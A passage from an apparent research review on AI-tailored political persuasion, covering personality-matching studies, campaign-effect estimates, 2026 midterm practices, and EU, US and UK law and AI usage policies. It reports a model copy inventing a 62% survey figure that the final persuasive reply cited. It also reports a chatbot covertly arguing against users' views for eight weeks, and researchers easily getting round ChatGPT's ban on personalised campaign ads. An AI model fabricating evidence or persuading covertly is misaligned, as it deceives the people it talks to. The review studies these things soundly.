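The combined version may have worked better because the private discussion kept the sympathy out of the final reply. In one case, the first copy of the model noted that the user was a teacher with a master's degree who probably valued diverse perspectives. The second copy invented a survey in which 62% of social media users supported content moderation, and the final reply cited it. But the combined version also had more opportunity to plan, and the researchers did not test planning without a profile, so the gain could have come from the planning alone.

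*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) connects the Big Five to persuasive conversations but doesn't test whether a profile helps. It uses probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, to estimate people's personality at each turn of a conversation. People who remained unpersuaded tended to score higher on neuroticism and, in the examples shown, lower on agreeableness. These scores changed during the conversation and seem to have reflected its tone. Someone losing patience with a chatbot will sound disagreeable whatever their usual personality, so the correlation doesn't show that disagreeable people are harder to persuade.

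### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A chatbot can also adapt to a person's state during the conversation, which may be more useful than knowing their stable traits. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions that person had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals.

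During the first two conversations, participants did not know that the chatbot could receive this data. They rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, the signals were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points (interval 0.06 to 1.07) towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. Participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

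These differences are large for such a small sample, and they may not have come from the chatbot interpreting the signals correctly. The chatbot with signals also had extra instructions, and it asked fewer questions. 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the signals, so it may have been more persuasive because it argued more and asked less. In a preliminary test, judges saw clear signs of emotional adaptation only when the model had both the signals and the instructions, but they did not check whether it had identified the emotions correctly. The researchers could test whether the signals mattered by giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate and pupil data.

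## What do small effects amount to in real campaigns?

Matching messages to personality probably wins a campaign very few extra supporters, roughly ten for every 100,000 people reached, though anything from almost none to about 500 is plausible. The best-known figure, 2,490 per 100,000, is the number of people whose rating of an ad crosses the middle of a scale, not the number who change their vote. In the 2026 US midterms, campaigns used AI to make ads, write copy and hold text conversations, but the reporting on those elections doesn't document any use of personality profiles. Even when the average effect is small, a few people can be seriously harmed, for example by scams.

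### From a rating to a vote

Elections are often close, so a campaign that reaches millions of people may need to move only a small fraction of them. This reasoning is sound if the assumed fraction is realistic. A shift of 2.5% of votes would decide many elections, but the figure of about 2.5% from Simchon and colleagues is not a share of votes.

The researchers simulated 100,000 ratings of real political ads to compare a perfect match in openness with the median mismatch. They counted how many more ratings were above 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale, when the match was perfect.

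A quick calculation gives nearly the same answer. If people's and ads' openness scores both follow a normal distribution, the median mismatch is about 0.95 standard deviations. At 0.07 or 0.08 points per standard deviation, replacing that mismatch with a perfect match raises ratings by about 0.07 points. If ratings are centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1.1, about 0.36% of people fall within each hundredth of a point near the middle, so raising everyone's rating by 0.07 points moves about 2.5% of people past 3.

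The people counted as persuaded were already almost at the midpoint of the rating scale. A voter whose rating rises from 2.96 to 3.03 is counted, although her opinion of the ad has barely changed and she wasn't asked how she would vote. The simulation compares matched ads with mismatched ones, and it assumes that the campaign knows everyone's questionnaire score and that everyone reads the ad. With the smaller coefficient for ChatGPT's ads (0.03), the same calculation gives about 1,000 people.

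Simchon and colleagues also report a gain of 11,405 per 100,000 for going from the worst possible match to the best. A campaign could gain that much only if it had been sending everyone the least suitable ad.

### A step-by-step estimate

A better estimate has to include what happens outside a survey. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In one of the paper's experiments, Americans watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher a month later.

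The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would remain if people saw the message as a YouTube ad they couldn't skip. The median guess was 14%, but guesses ranged from 1% to 60%. The table applies these figures to 100,000 people who see an ad.

| Step | Value | Basis | Extra supporters per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect right after watching in a survey | 13 points | Experiment | 13,000 |
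| Share of the effect that remains with real-world attention | 14% | Median expert guess | 1,820 |
| Share left after a month | 38% (5 of 13 points) | Experiment | 700 |
| Gain from matching, compared with a generic ad | 10% | Assumption | 70 |
| Share of the gain left with inferred scores | 30% | Typical accuracy with Facebook data | 21 |
| Share left if a rival does the same with half the reach | 50% | Assumption | About 10 |

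The first three rows estimate the effect of the ad, and the last three estimate how much the profile adds. The assumed 10% gain is fairly generous. Personal information made conversations about 5% more persuasive in the *Science* studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the large experiments with single written messages found no reliable gain.

With less favourable assumptions (the lowest expert guess and a 5% gain), the answer is less than one person per 100,000. The most favourable assumptions are the highest expert guess, a correlation of 0.50, no rival, and a gain of one-third, which the experiments by Argyle and colleagues were too small to rule out. All four must hold at once for the answer to reach 500 people per 100,000, or half a percentage point, which is enough to decide a very close race.

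The table may also overstate the effect on elections, because opinions on college tuition are easier to change than votes for well-known candidates. Ads in the 59 experiments by Coppock and colleagues shifted voting intention by only 0.7 points. If the baseline effect were 0.7 points instead of 13, the profile would add about one supporter for every 180,000 people reached.

It is hardest to estimate how much of a campaign's effect a rival would cancel. If both sides target the same people with equal skill and money, their gains roughly cancel out. There is some evidence that a later message can undo an earlier one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and later corrections reversed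 the increases. A real rival can't count on reaching the same voters afterwards, so some of the first campaign's gains may last.

By the same estimate, a generic ad wins 700 supporters per 100,000 people before rivals respond, and matching the ad to personality adds 21. A campaign would gain as much by showing the generic ad to another 3,000 people. That would cost $150 at $50 per 1,000 views, a price that campaign professionals quoted to Chen and colleagues for the 2024 election. A campaign should therefore pay very little to buy or build 100,000 personality profiles. Matching could still be worthwhile for a company that already holds the data, because writing the extra versions of the ad costs it almost nothing.

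### How long persuasion lasts

Several experiments questioned people again after a few weeks.

| What people saw or did | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Political conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about tuition for immigrants | Five weeks | 57% |
| Video of the teacher on the same issue | Five weeks | 56% |
| Conversation with a chatbot that favoured social media | Three weeks | 60% |

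The second and third rows average the results of three questions. The estimate above used the tuition question alone, where 38% of the effect remained. Using 57% would raise the final figure from ten people to about 16. These results are for persuasion in general, and the extra effect of using a profile may fade faster or more slowly.

Lasting effects don't always win supporters, either. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views. The model made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days but could not make them more confident. Such conversations may therefore do little to strengthen the views of a campaign's own supporters, and an opponent's supporters who become less sure may still vote as before.

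### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Repeated exposure might make up for small effects, particularly if people trust the chatbot and use it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built a chatbot platform similar to ChatGPT and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began.

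For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The hidden persuasion moved this vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

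The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to the hidden version never had a conversation that mentioned it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When basic income did come up, the sentences about it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

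Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden persuasion moved those who received it by 0.068 standard deviations on a three-question scale, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation (0.36). Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

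Some of the gap may exist because persuasion fades over time, and researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The hidden persuasion's effect was about three times the overall average among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey. That comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to talk about.

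The hidden persuasion also slightly annoyed users, who found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, or train it specifically to persuade, but users would then be more likely to notice. The chatbot wasn't instructed to use personality, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from profiles. But it suggests that a profile would not solve the main problem, which is that people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

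### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conversation with Claude persuaded people about as well as videos did, including real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models have done better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), conversations with four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video advocating it. But everyone in these experiments had to watch the video or talk to the chatbot.

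Getting people to start a conversation is much harder than showing them an ad. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to their chatbot, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of about $74. Other recruitment methods lowered the cost per supporter to as little as $48, compared with the researchers' estimate of $100 for ordinary video ads.

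Claims that chatbots persuade people more cheaply than ads, which draw on these figures, depend on the researchers' assumption that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world while chatbots keep all of theirs. The 1% was the lowest of 12 expert guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor chatbots. With the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per supporter instead of $100, roughly a tenth of the cost for conversations recruited with the first Meta ads.

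Reach is limited too. When Chen and colleagues offered people $1 to talk to the chatbot, 8,253 people saw the offer and only 73 made at least two statements in a conversation. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 supporters. If personal information made the conversations 5% more persuasive, they would win fewer than 3,000 additional supporters.

### What campaigns did in 2026

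Campaigns have used text messages to hold such conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had chatbots text voters although he is "personally pretty against AI". The campaign supplies approved material, and the chatbot answers questions, records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. Javaid's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone replies.

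Few people reply to these texts. Vector Political, one of the companies selling this service, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of the year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign with a reply rate of 1.7%. At that rate, texting 100,000 voters produces 1,700 conversations. If each had the lasting 5-point effect from the survey experiments, which is optimistic for a short exchange of texts, the campaign would gain 85 supporters. If using personal information made the conversations 5% more effective, the campaign would gain about four more.

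Far more money went into AI-made advertisements. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 of them by early September, with spending of just under $80 million. The project looked for disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, so it missed ads without these. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a later total of $187 million and reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That total covers the cost of showing the ads. An AI-generated video shown to everyone in a state involves no personal targeting.

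Most other uses were routine. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) mentions using AI to write fundraising copy, adapt existing content and analyse data. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists also used it to simulate voters' reactions to events and follow trends on social media. The Washington Post reported in September that candidates were paying for subscriptions to AI models, which suggests they used the models but doesn't show what for.

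None of these reports describes a campaign that gave a model voters' personality scores or wrote different messages for different personalities. The closest documented practice is microtargeting by stated concerns, which means recording what voters say in conversations and using it to plan later messages. Vendors want to target more narrowly, and *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that data from this election will help them show future ads to "hyper-specific audiences".

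Campaigns may have used personality targeting without anyone reporting it. Vector Political says its clients don't like to publicise their use of AI texting, partly because they are unsure how the public will react. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people in the US and UK do judge campaigns more harshly for using AI to contact voters, and also for trying to persuade them. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that the public learned about Cambridge Analytica's work for Trump only afterwards, and that the same could happen with AI in 2026.

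Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had been powerful, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't show whether the ads worked, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the ads.

### What averages miss

An average effect near zero can include a large effect on a few people. If a message moves 1% of its readers by 20 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.2 points, too small for most experiments on tailored messages to detect. Simchon and colleagues mention a reported Facebook technology that could identify teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". An ad shown at such a moment could hurt a teenager even if it had little effect on most people. Facebook apparently never offered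 the technology to advertisers, but it shows why a temporary vulnerability may matter more than a stable trait.

Scams can also be profitable when very few people fall for them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) lists scams and harmful health decisions among the main dangers of persuasive AI. Suppose a scam takes $2,000 from each victim, and tailoring raises the number of victims from 10 to 15 per 100,000 people contacted. The scammer gains another $10,000, but an experiment would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect the change. AI can persuade people to give money. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations, but the experiment didn't compare tailored appeals with generic ones.

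Small effects can also be profitable for honest sellers of expensive products. In the beauty campaign on Facebook, matching added about one sale per 67,000 people compared with the best single set of ads. That is worth little to a cosmetics seller, but at that rate a company that earns $5,000 from each sale of a financial product would gain about 7.5 cents per person, more than the five cents that a political video ad cost per view in 2024. People probably think harder about buying a financial product than a lipstick, so the same response rate may not apply, but a mistake would also cost them much more.

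Campaigns can also make contradictory promises to different groups. In 2024, groups backed by Elon Musk ran ads on Meta's platforms about Kamala Harris and the war in Gaza. According to Syracuse University's IDJC, the ads stressed her support for Israel in Michigan and her concern for Palestinians in Pennsylvania, apparently to put off Arab and Muslim voters in the first state and Jewish voters in the second. This targeting relied on place and group identity and needed neither AI nor personality scores.

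Such ads would be a problem even if they changed no votes, because voters can't hold a candidate to a promise that others never hear, and rivals can't answer it. Researchers were able to find and compare the Gaza ads, but if a chatbot makes each promise in a private text conversation, there may be nothing public to compare.

The same methods can also do good. Simon suggests that persuasive models could help people quit smoking, and Costello and colleagues mention research in which models addressed doubts about vaccines. If a tailored message got 20 more smokers per 100,000 to quit, it would be well worth sending, because the extra text costs almost nothing and the benefit could last for decades.

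## Which laws and company rules already apply?

In the European Union, a campaign needs a voter's explicit consent before it uses her personal data to target her with political ads online. It can't use profiling based on data about her health or politics, even with her consent. The United States has no comparable rule, and most personality targeting is legal there. Company rules also vary. OpenAI forbids campaigns from using its models to mass-produce messages, while Anthropic's current policy is mainly about deception and manipulation.

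An example helps show the differences. A campaign uses a model to infer from a voter's public posts that she is anxious. The model then writes her a message about recent burglaries in her town, presenting the candidate as the person who will keep her family safe. The campaign sends the message, which is entirely true, to her phone.

### Inferring that a voter is anxious

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, using software to evaluate or predict something about a person counts as profiling. This includes guessing a named voter's neuroticism from her posts, even if she made them public. The GDPR permits profiling, but a campaign needs a legal basis for it, such as the voter's consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't override, and has to tell her about it. If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the campaign must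 stop.

The rules are much stricter for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. A campaign can use these only with explicit consent or under a few narrow exceptions. Personality isn't on the list, so an extraversion score is ordinary personal data. Anxiety is harder to classify because health includes mental health. A record that someone probably has an anxiety disorder is health data, while a neuroticism score slightly above average probably isn't. A campaign that inferred anxiety from posts about panic attacks or medication would struggle to argue that it wasn't using health data, whatever it called the result.

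The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered how this applies to online platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The board does not rule out that choosing which content to show someone could be such a decision, notably where it can have "serious consequences for individuals". A single message about burglaries would probably not count as one.

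These rules may change, but a proposed reform of EU data and cookie law is still at an early stage. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, when Parliament had none (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

### Consent to political targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* adds much tighter limits for political advertising. They have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Article 18 sets three conditions for using personal data to target or deliver political ads online, and the campaign in the example fails at least two of them.

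The campaign must have "collected the personal data from the data subject", meaning the voter herself. This rules out buying personality scores from a data broker, and would have ruled out Kogan's use of friends' likes. It is less clear whether the rule allows a score inferred from messages the voter sent to the campaign, because she supplied the messages but not the score. The regulation's recitals, non-binding introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, describe inferred data as collected "indirectly", which suggests that such a score does not meet the requirement.

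She must also have given explicit consent "separately for the purpose of political advertising". Agreeing to a website's general terms isn't enough, and a recital adds that the requirement applies even if she had made the data public. If she refuses a website's request for this consent, the website must offer her an equivalent way to use the service without political ads.

The last condition prohibits profiling that uses special categories of data, even with consent. Another recital applies the ban to sensitive facts that a campaign infers from ordinary data, "regardless of whether that categorisation is true", and adds that the category's label should not matter. A campaign therefore could not defend itself by showing that its scores were inaccurate, or by labelling people it suspects of having an anxiety disorder "security-minded".

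Political opinions are also a special category, which may matter more in practice than whether anxiety counts as one. A campaign usually wants to reach anxious people who might vote for it. If it combines the anxiety score with an estimate of party support, it is profiling people by their politics. Using an openness score to find people on the left could raise the same problem.

Personality targeting can still be legal under these conditions. A voter could fill in a questionnaire on a party's website and tick a separate box agreeing to its use in political advertising. If the party then sent her messages based only on her extraversion, it would appear to comply with Article 18. The recitals suggest that advertising services could stop advertisers from combining more than five categories of data, but targeting a single trait would require only one category, which was enough in the experiments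 by Tappin and colleagues.

Article 19 would also require the party to state with each ad which groups it targeted, which categories of personal data it used and why it chose them. The party would have to say whether it used AI "to target or deliver the political advertisement". That wording doesn't cover writing the ad, so the party would have to disclose that software had selected the voter for her extraversion, but apparently not that a model had written the text.

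### Does "targeting" cover the wording?

Article 3 defines targeting techniques as techniques for addressing a political ad "only to a specific person or group of persons", or excluding them, on the basis of personal data. Because this definition describes who receives an ad rather than how it is worded, a campaign might argue that it targets nobody if it contacts every voter in a town and changes only the tone of each message.

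That argument is probably wrong. The regulation defines a political advertisement as a single "instance" of political advertising, so the message for anxious voters and the message for calm voters are two advertisements. The campaign uses personal data to address each one to only some of the town.

Another part of Article 18 supports this reading. Parties may send newsletters to their members and subscribers without meeting the three conditions, but only if they don't use personal data to choose "the recipients and the messages they receive". The legislators evidently had the choice of message in mind as well as the recipient. *Political advertising in the EU*, by the Green member of the European Parliament Alexandra Geese, likewise describes targeting as "customised political messages to a specific person or group of people". Her description isn't binding, though, and a recital says only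 that targeting "usually" comes with tailored content.

It is less clear how the rules apply to conversations. Suppose a party puts a chatbot on its public website. A visitor mentions that she has slept badly since a burglary nearby, and the chatbot becomes more reassuring and talks about police patrols. The party didn't select her, and she volunteered the information. But each reply goes to one person and depends on her personal data, so the party may need her explicit consent before the chatbot adapts its replies to her. If her poor sleep counts as health data, consent may not be enough.

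The limits in Article 18 also apply only to online advertising, so they don't cover a printed letter, even one tailored to the reader's personality. Email is plainly online, but whether an ordinary text message counts is arguable, because the regulation doesn't define "online". The limits still apply when a campaign does the work itself, since the definition of political advertising includes "in-house activities".

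Regulators haven't settled these questions. In a discussion paper for a March 2026 event, the EDPB (2026) asked how companies distinguish "permissible personalisation" from "prohibited profiling". Its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records that participants found the line unclear and wanted examples. The EDPB was still drafting its guidelines at the time. Several speakers said that political targeting increasingly relies on "personality traits inferred from writing styles or consumption habits". The report names no campaigns, so these claims are weak evidence of actual practice, but coverage of the 2026 US midterms offered even less.

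### Why Meta and Google left the market

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop running political ads in the EU before the regulation applied in full. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would end political, electoral and social issue ads there in early October. Both blamed the new rules, which they considered too broad and uncertain to work with.

Meta would have found the rules hard to follow even if every advertiser had stopped targeting by personality. Article 18 also covers "ad-delivery techniques", meaning software that uses personal data to increase an ad's reach, and Meta's auctions do this for all ads. A single ad aimed at every adult in Belgium would therefore still have needed users' explicit consent.

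Many other platforms and publishers, including smaller ones, have also cut back on political ads or stopped selling them. Participants at the EDPB event said the easiest way to comply was to avoid Articles 18 and 19 altogether. They said consent systems were too expensive for smaller publishers, and that no tool for collecting this kind of consent was widely available. Some warned that voters were missing information about local elections. The regulation has therefore removed many ordinary ads along with the targeted ones, although campaigns can still post on their own pages, email their supporters and run chatbots.

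For other advertising, the main EU limit on platforms is the Digital Services Act. It bars online platforms from using profiling based on special categories of data to target any ad, commercial or political. It also bars them from showing profile-based ads to users they know to be minors. The EDPB confirms that the ban on sensitive profiling applies even where the GDPR would allow a platform to use the data. A platform may still show adult extraverts a phone ad set at a party, and neither ban covers a campaign that messages voters directly.

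Outsiders can't easily tell how well platforms follow these rules. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the act "has so far failed to increase transparency" about whether large platforms' safeguards against harmful advertising work.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with psychological influence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits certain vulnerabilities to distort behaviour. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

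The burglary message probably breaks neither ban. An anxious temperament isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, which are age, disability, and a specific social or economic situation. A lasting anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but the ban would still apply only if the campaign distorted the voter's behaviour and risked significant harm. The act's recitals describe such harm mainly as damage to physical or mental health or to financial interests. Voting for a different candidate doesn't fit that description well, and a true message about crime looks more like ordinary persuasion than manipulation.

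A scam chatbot that frightens confused pensioners into transferring their savings fits much better, because age is on the list and the financial harm is obvious. Most uses of personality targeting fall between these cases. An ad that persuades an impulsive person to take out an expensive loan could cause serious harm, but impulsiveness isn't a listed vulnerability, so a regulator would need to show that the borrower was poor or in debt, or that the ad was manipulative or deceptive.

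The act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. This classification doesn't ban them, but their developers will have to manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a canvassing route. A model that writes to voters is more likely to be covered, and a campaign that used a general chatbot this way could become subject to the developer's duties.

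These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. The duties will therefore not yet apply during France's presidential election in spring 2027.

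### The United States and Britain

No US federal law bans microtargeting or requires consent to it. The campaign in the example could infer that the voter is anxious and tailor a message to her anxiety without telling her why she received it.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It used this power against Cambridge Analytica for making a false promise to app users, and it could do the same to a quiz company that lied about selling personality scores. But political persuasion isn't commerce, so the commission doesn't generally police what a campaign tells voters. A retailer's false claim is illegal whether or not the ad is tailored. A truthful ad tailored to a shopper's personality is very unlikely to be legally unfair, because unfairness requires substantial harm that the shopper could not reasonably avoid.

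About twenty states have general privacy laws, and California's explicitly covers inferences about a person's "psychological trends". Californians can ask a company covered by the law what it has inferred about their personality and tell it not to sell that information. Most of the state laws also let people opt out of targeted advertising, and of profiling for decisions about things like credit, housing or jobs, but the profiling opt-out doesn't cover a campaign's choice of which message to send. The laws mostly apply to businesses above a certain size, so campaigns are usually exempt.

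More than half of US states regulate AI-generated content in election campaigns. Their laws mainly concern realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates, and typically require a label or ban deceptive material close to an election. They would probably not cover a truthful text message written for an anxious voter. A phone call might be different, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on robocalls. A campaign therefore generally needs consent before using such a voice to call a mobile phone.

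The First Amendment limits how much further legislators can go, because political speech has the strongest protection. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections on First Amendment grounds. *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) is closer to personality targeting. In that case the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. The court reasoned that the state had restricted speech by singling out marketing as a forbidden use of the data. A law that allowed personality scores for research but banned them in campaign messages would face a similar objection.

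Britain's rules are somewhere in between. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so an anxiety score has much the same legal status there, but it has no equivalent of Article 18. British law allows registered parties to process data on political opinions for campaigning, within limits. A party generally needs consent to send political messages by email or text, because the privacy regulator counts them as marketing. Digital campaign material must also show who is responsible for it. If someone has consented to emails in general, a party could therefore probably tailor them to that person's personality, as long as it was open about the profiling and stopped if the person objected.

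### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

A company that supplies a language model may prohibit tailored messages that the law permits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. They also prohibit using the models to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, "personal traits" or biometric data.

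OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the company's models for speeches, internal memos and data analysis, but not for public-facing chatbots, for deciding which voter gets which message, or for "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

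Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* did not allow anyone to use its model Claude "for targeted political campaigns", and a later version of its rules banned personalised vote targeting based on individual profiles. The universal standards in the current *Usage Policy* contain no such clause, but they do ban false or misleading information about elections and mass automated messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin". The policy also forbids services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions.

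The table applies both companies' rules to the example.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Infer from her posts that she is anxious | Forbidden as classification by personal traits | Unclear: the policy bans scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent |
| Write a true message to suit her | Forbidden if it is part of a mass campaign, even with human review | Apparently allowed, unless it is manipulative |
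| Send such messages automatically | Forbidden | Apparently allowed if the messages don't hide that AI wrote them |

Anthropic's policy also prohibits abusive practices that exploit people, and its examples include "age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation". This wording closely matches the AI Act's list, and neither includes personality. However, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content as a legitimate request that Claude should fulfil.

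Both policies restrict commercial advertising much less. A shop that already knew its customers' personality scores could apparently ask either company's models to write a phone ad that appeals to extraverts, as Matz and colleagues did. Under OpenAI's policy, however, it could not use the model to work out which customers were extraverts.

OpenAI's reason in 2024 was that it was "still working to understand how effective" its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Its stated aim now is to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. The current rule covers generic mass messages as well as tailored ones, which makes sense given that generic messages have persuaded people about as well as tailored ones in most of the large experiments. OpenAI also doesn't accept political advertisements in ChatGPT, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

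### Google, Meta and the problem of enforcement

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans uses that "violate applicable law or regulations", so using Google's models to break the EU's targeting rules would also break Google's terms. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Google's election material concentrates on deception and manipulated media. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, but Bernard found nothing about election safeguards for Llama in Meta's statement on the 2026 elections. Neither company appears to have a rule as specific as OpenAI's on individualised campaign messages. Among smaller companies, Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI has no clear election policy.

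Companies enforce their terms mainly by monitoring what people ask for. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, according to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI and Anthropic also have teams that investigate coordinated abuse. These efforts sometimes succeed, as when ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026).

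A request for a tailored message is hard to recognise. OpenAI already banned personalised campaign materials when the Mozilla Foundation tested ChatGPT for the 2024 elections, but Mozilla's researchers still produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. Later models may refuse more often, but a campaign can infer a person's traits with other software and then ask for a short message to someone who worries about burglary. That request doesn't include a personality score, and there is no sign in it that thousands more will follow. The provider would have to notice the pattern across many requests.

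In Anthropic's published tests for its election rules, two Claude models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time to 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. In simulated conversations about running influence operations, they did so 90% and 94% of the time. The harmful requests Anthropic describes involve misinformation, fake personas and other deception, so the results are little evidence of how the models handle requests for truthful messages written for anxious people. Writing such a message might count as an appropriate response under the current policy.

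Monitoring doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers. Anyone can download Llama, and if a campaign does, Meta can't see its prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama models to be more persuasive in their political experiments, so a well-funded campaign could presumably do the same without a provider's permission.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they promise if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, which some critics highlighted, according to Fortune (2025). Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules. The current ban on mass campaign messages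 is consistent with OpenAI handling persuasion through usage rules. These rules restrict what customers do, but they can't delay a model's release as a framework can.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, the EU also asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including through personalised targeting. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

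These documents concern very large-scale harm, such as a model shifting the beliefs of whole populations. A developer could test thoroughly for such harm and still release a model that writes the burglary message whenever someone asks.

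## Which further rules would work, judged by the evidence?

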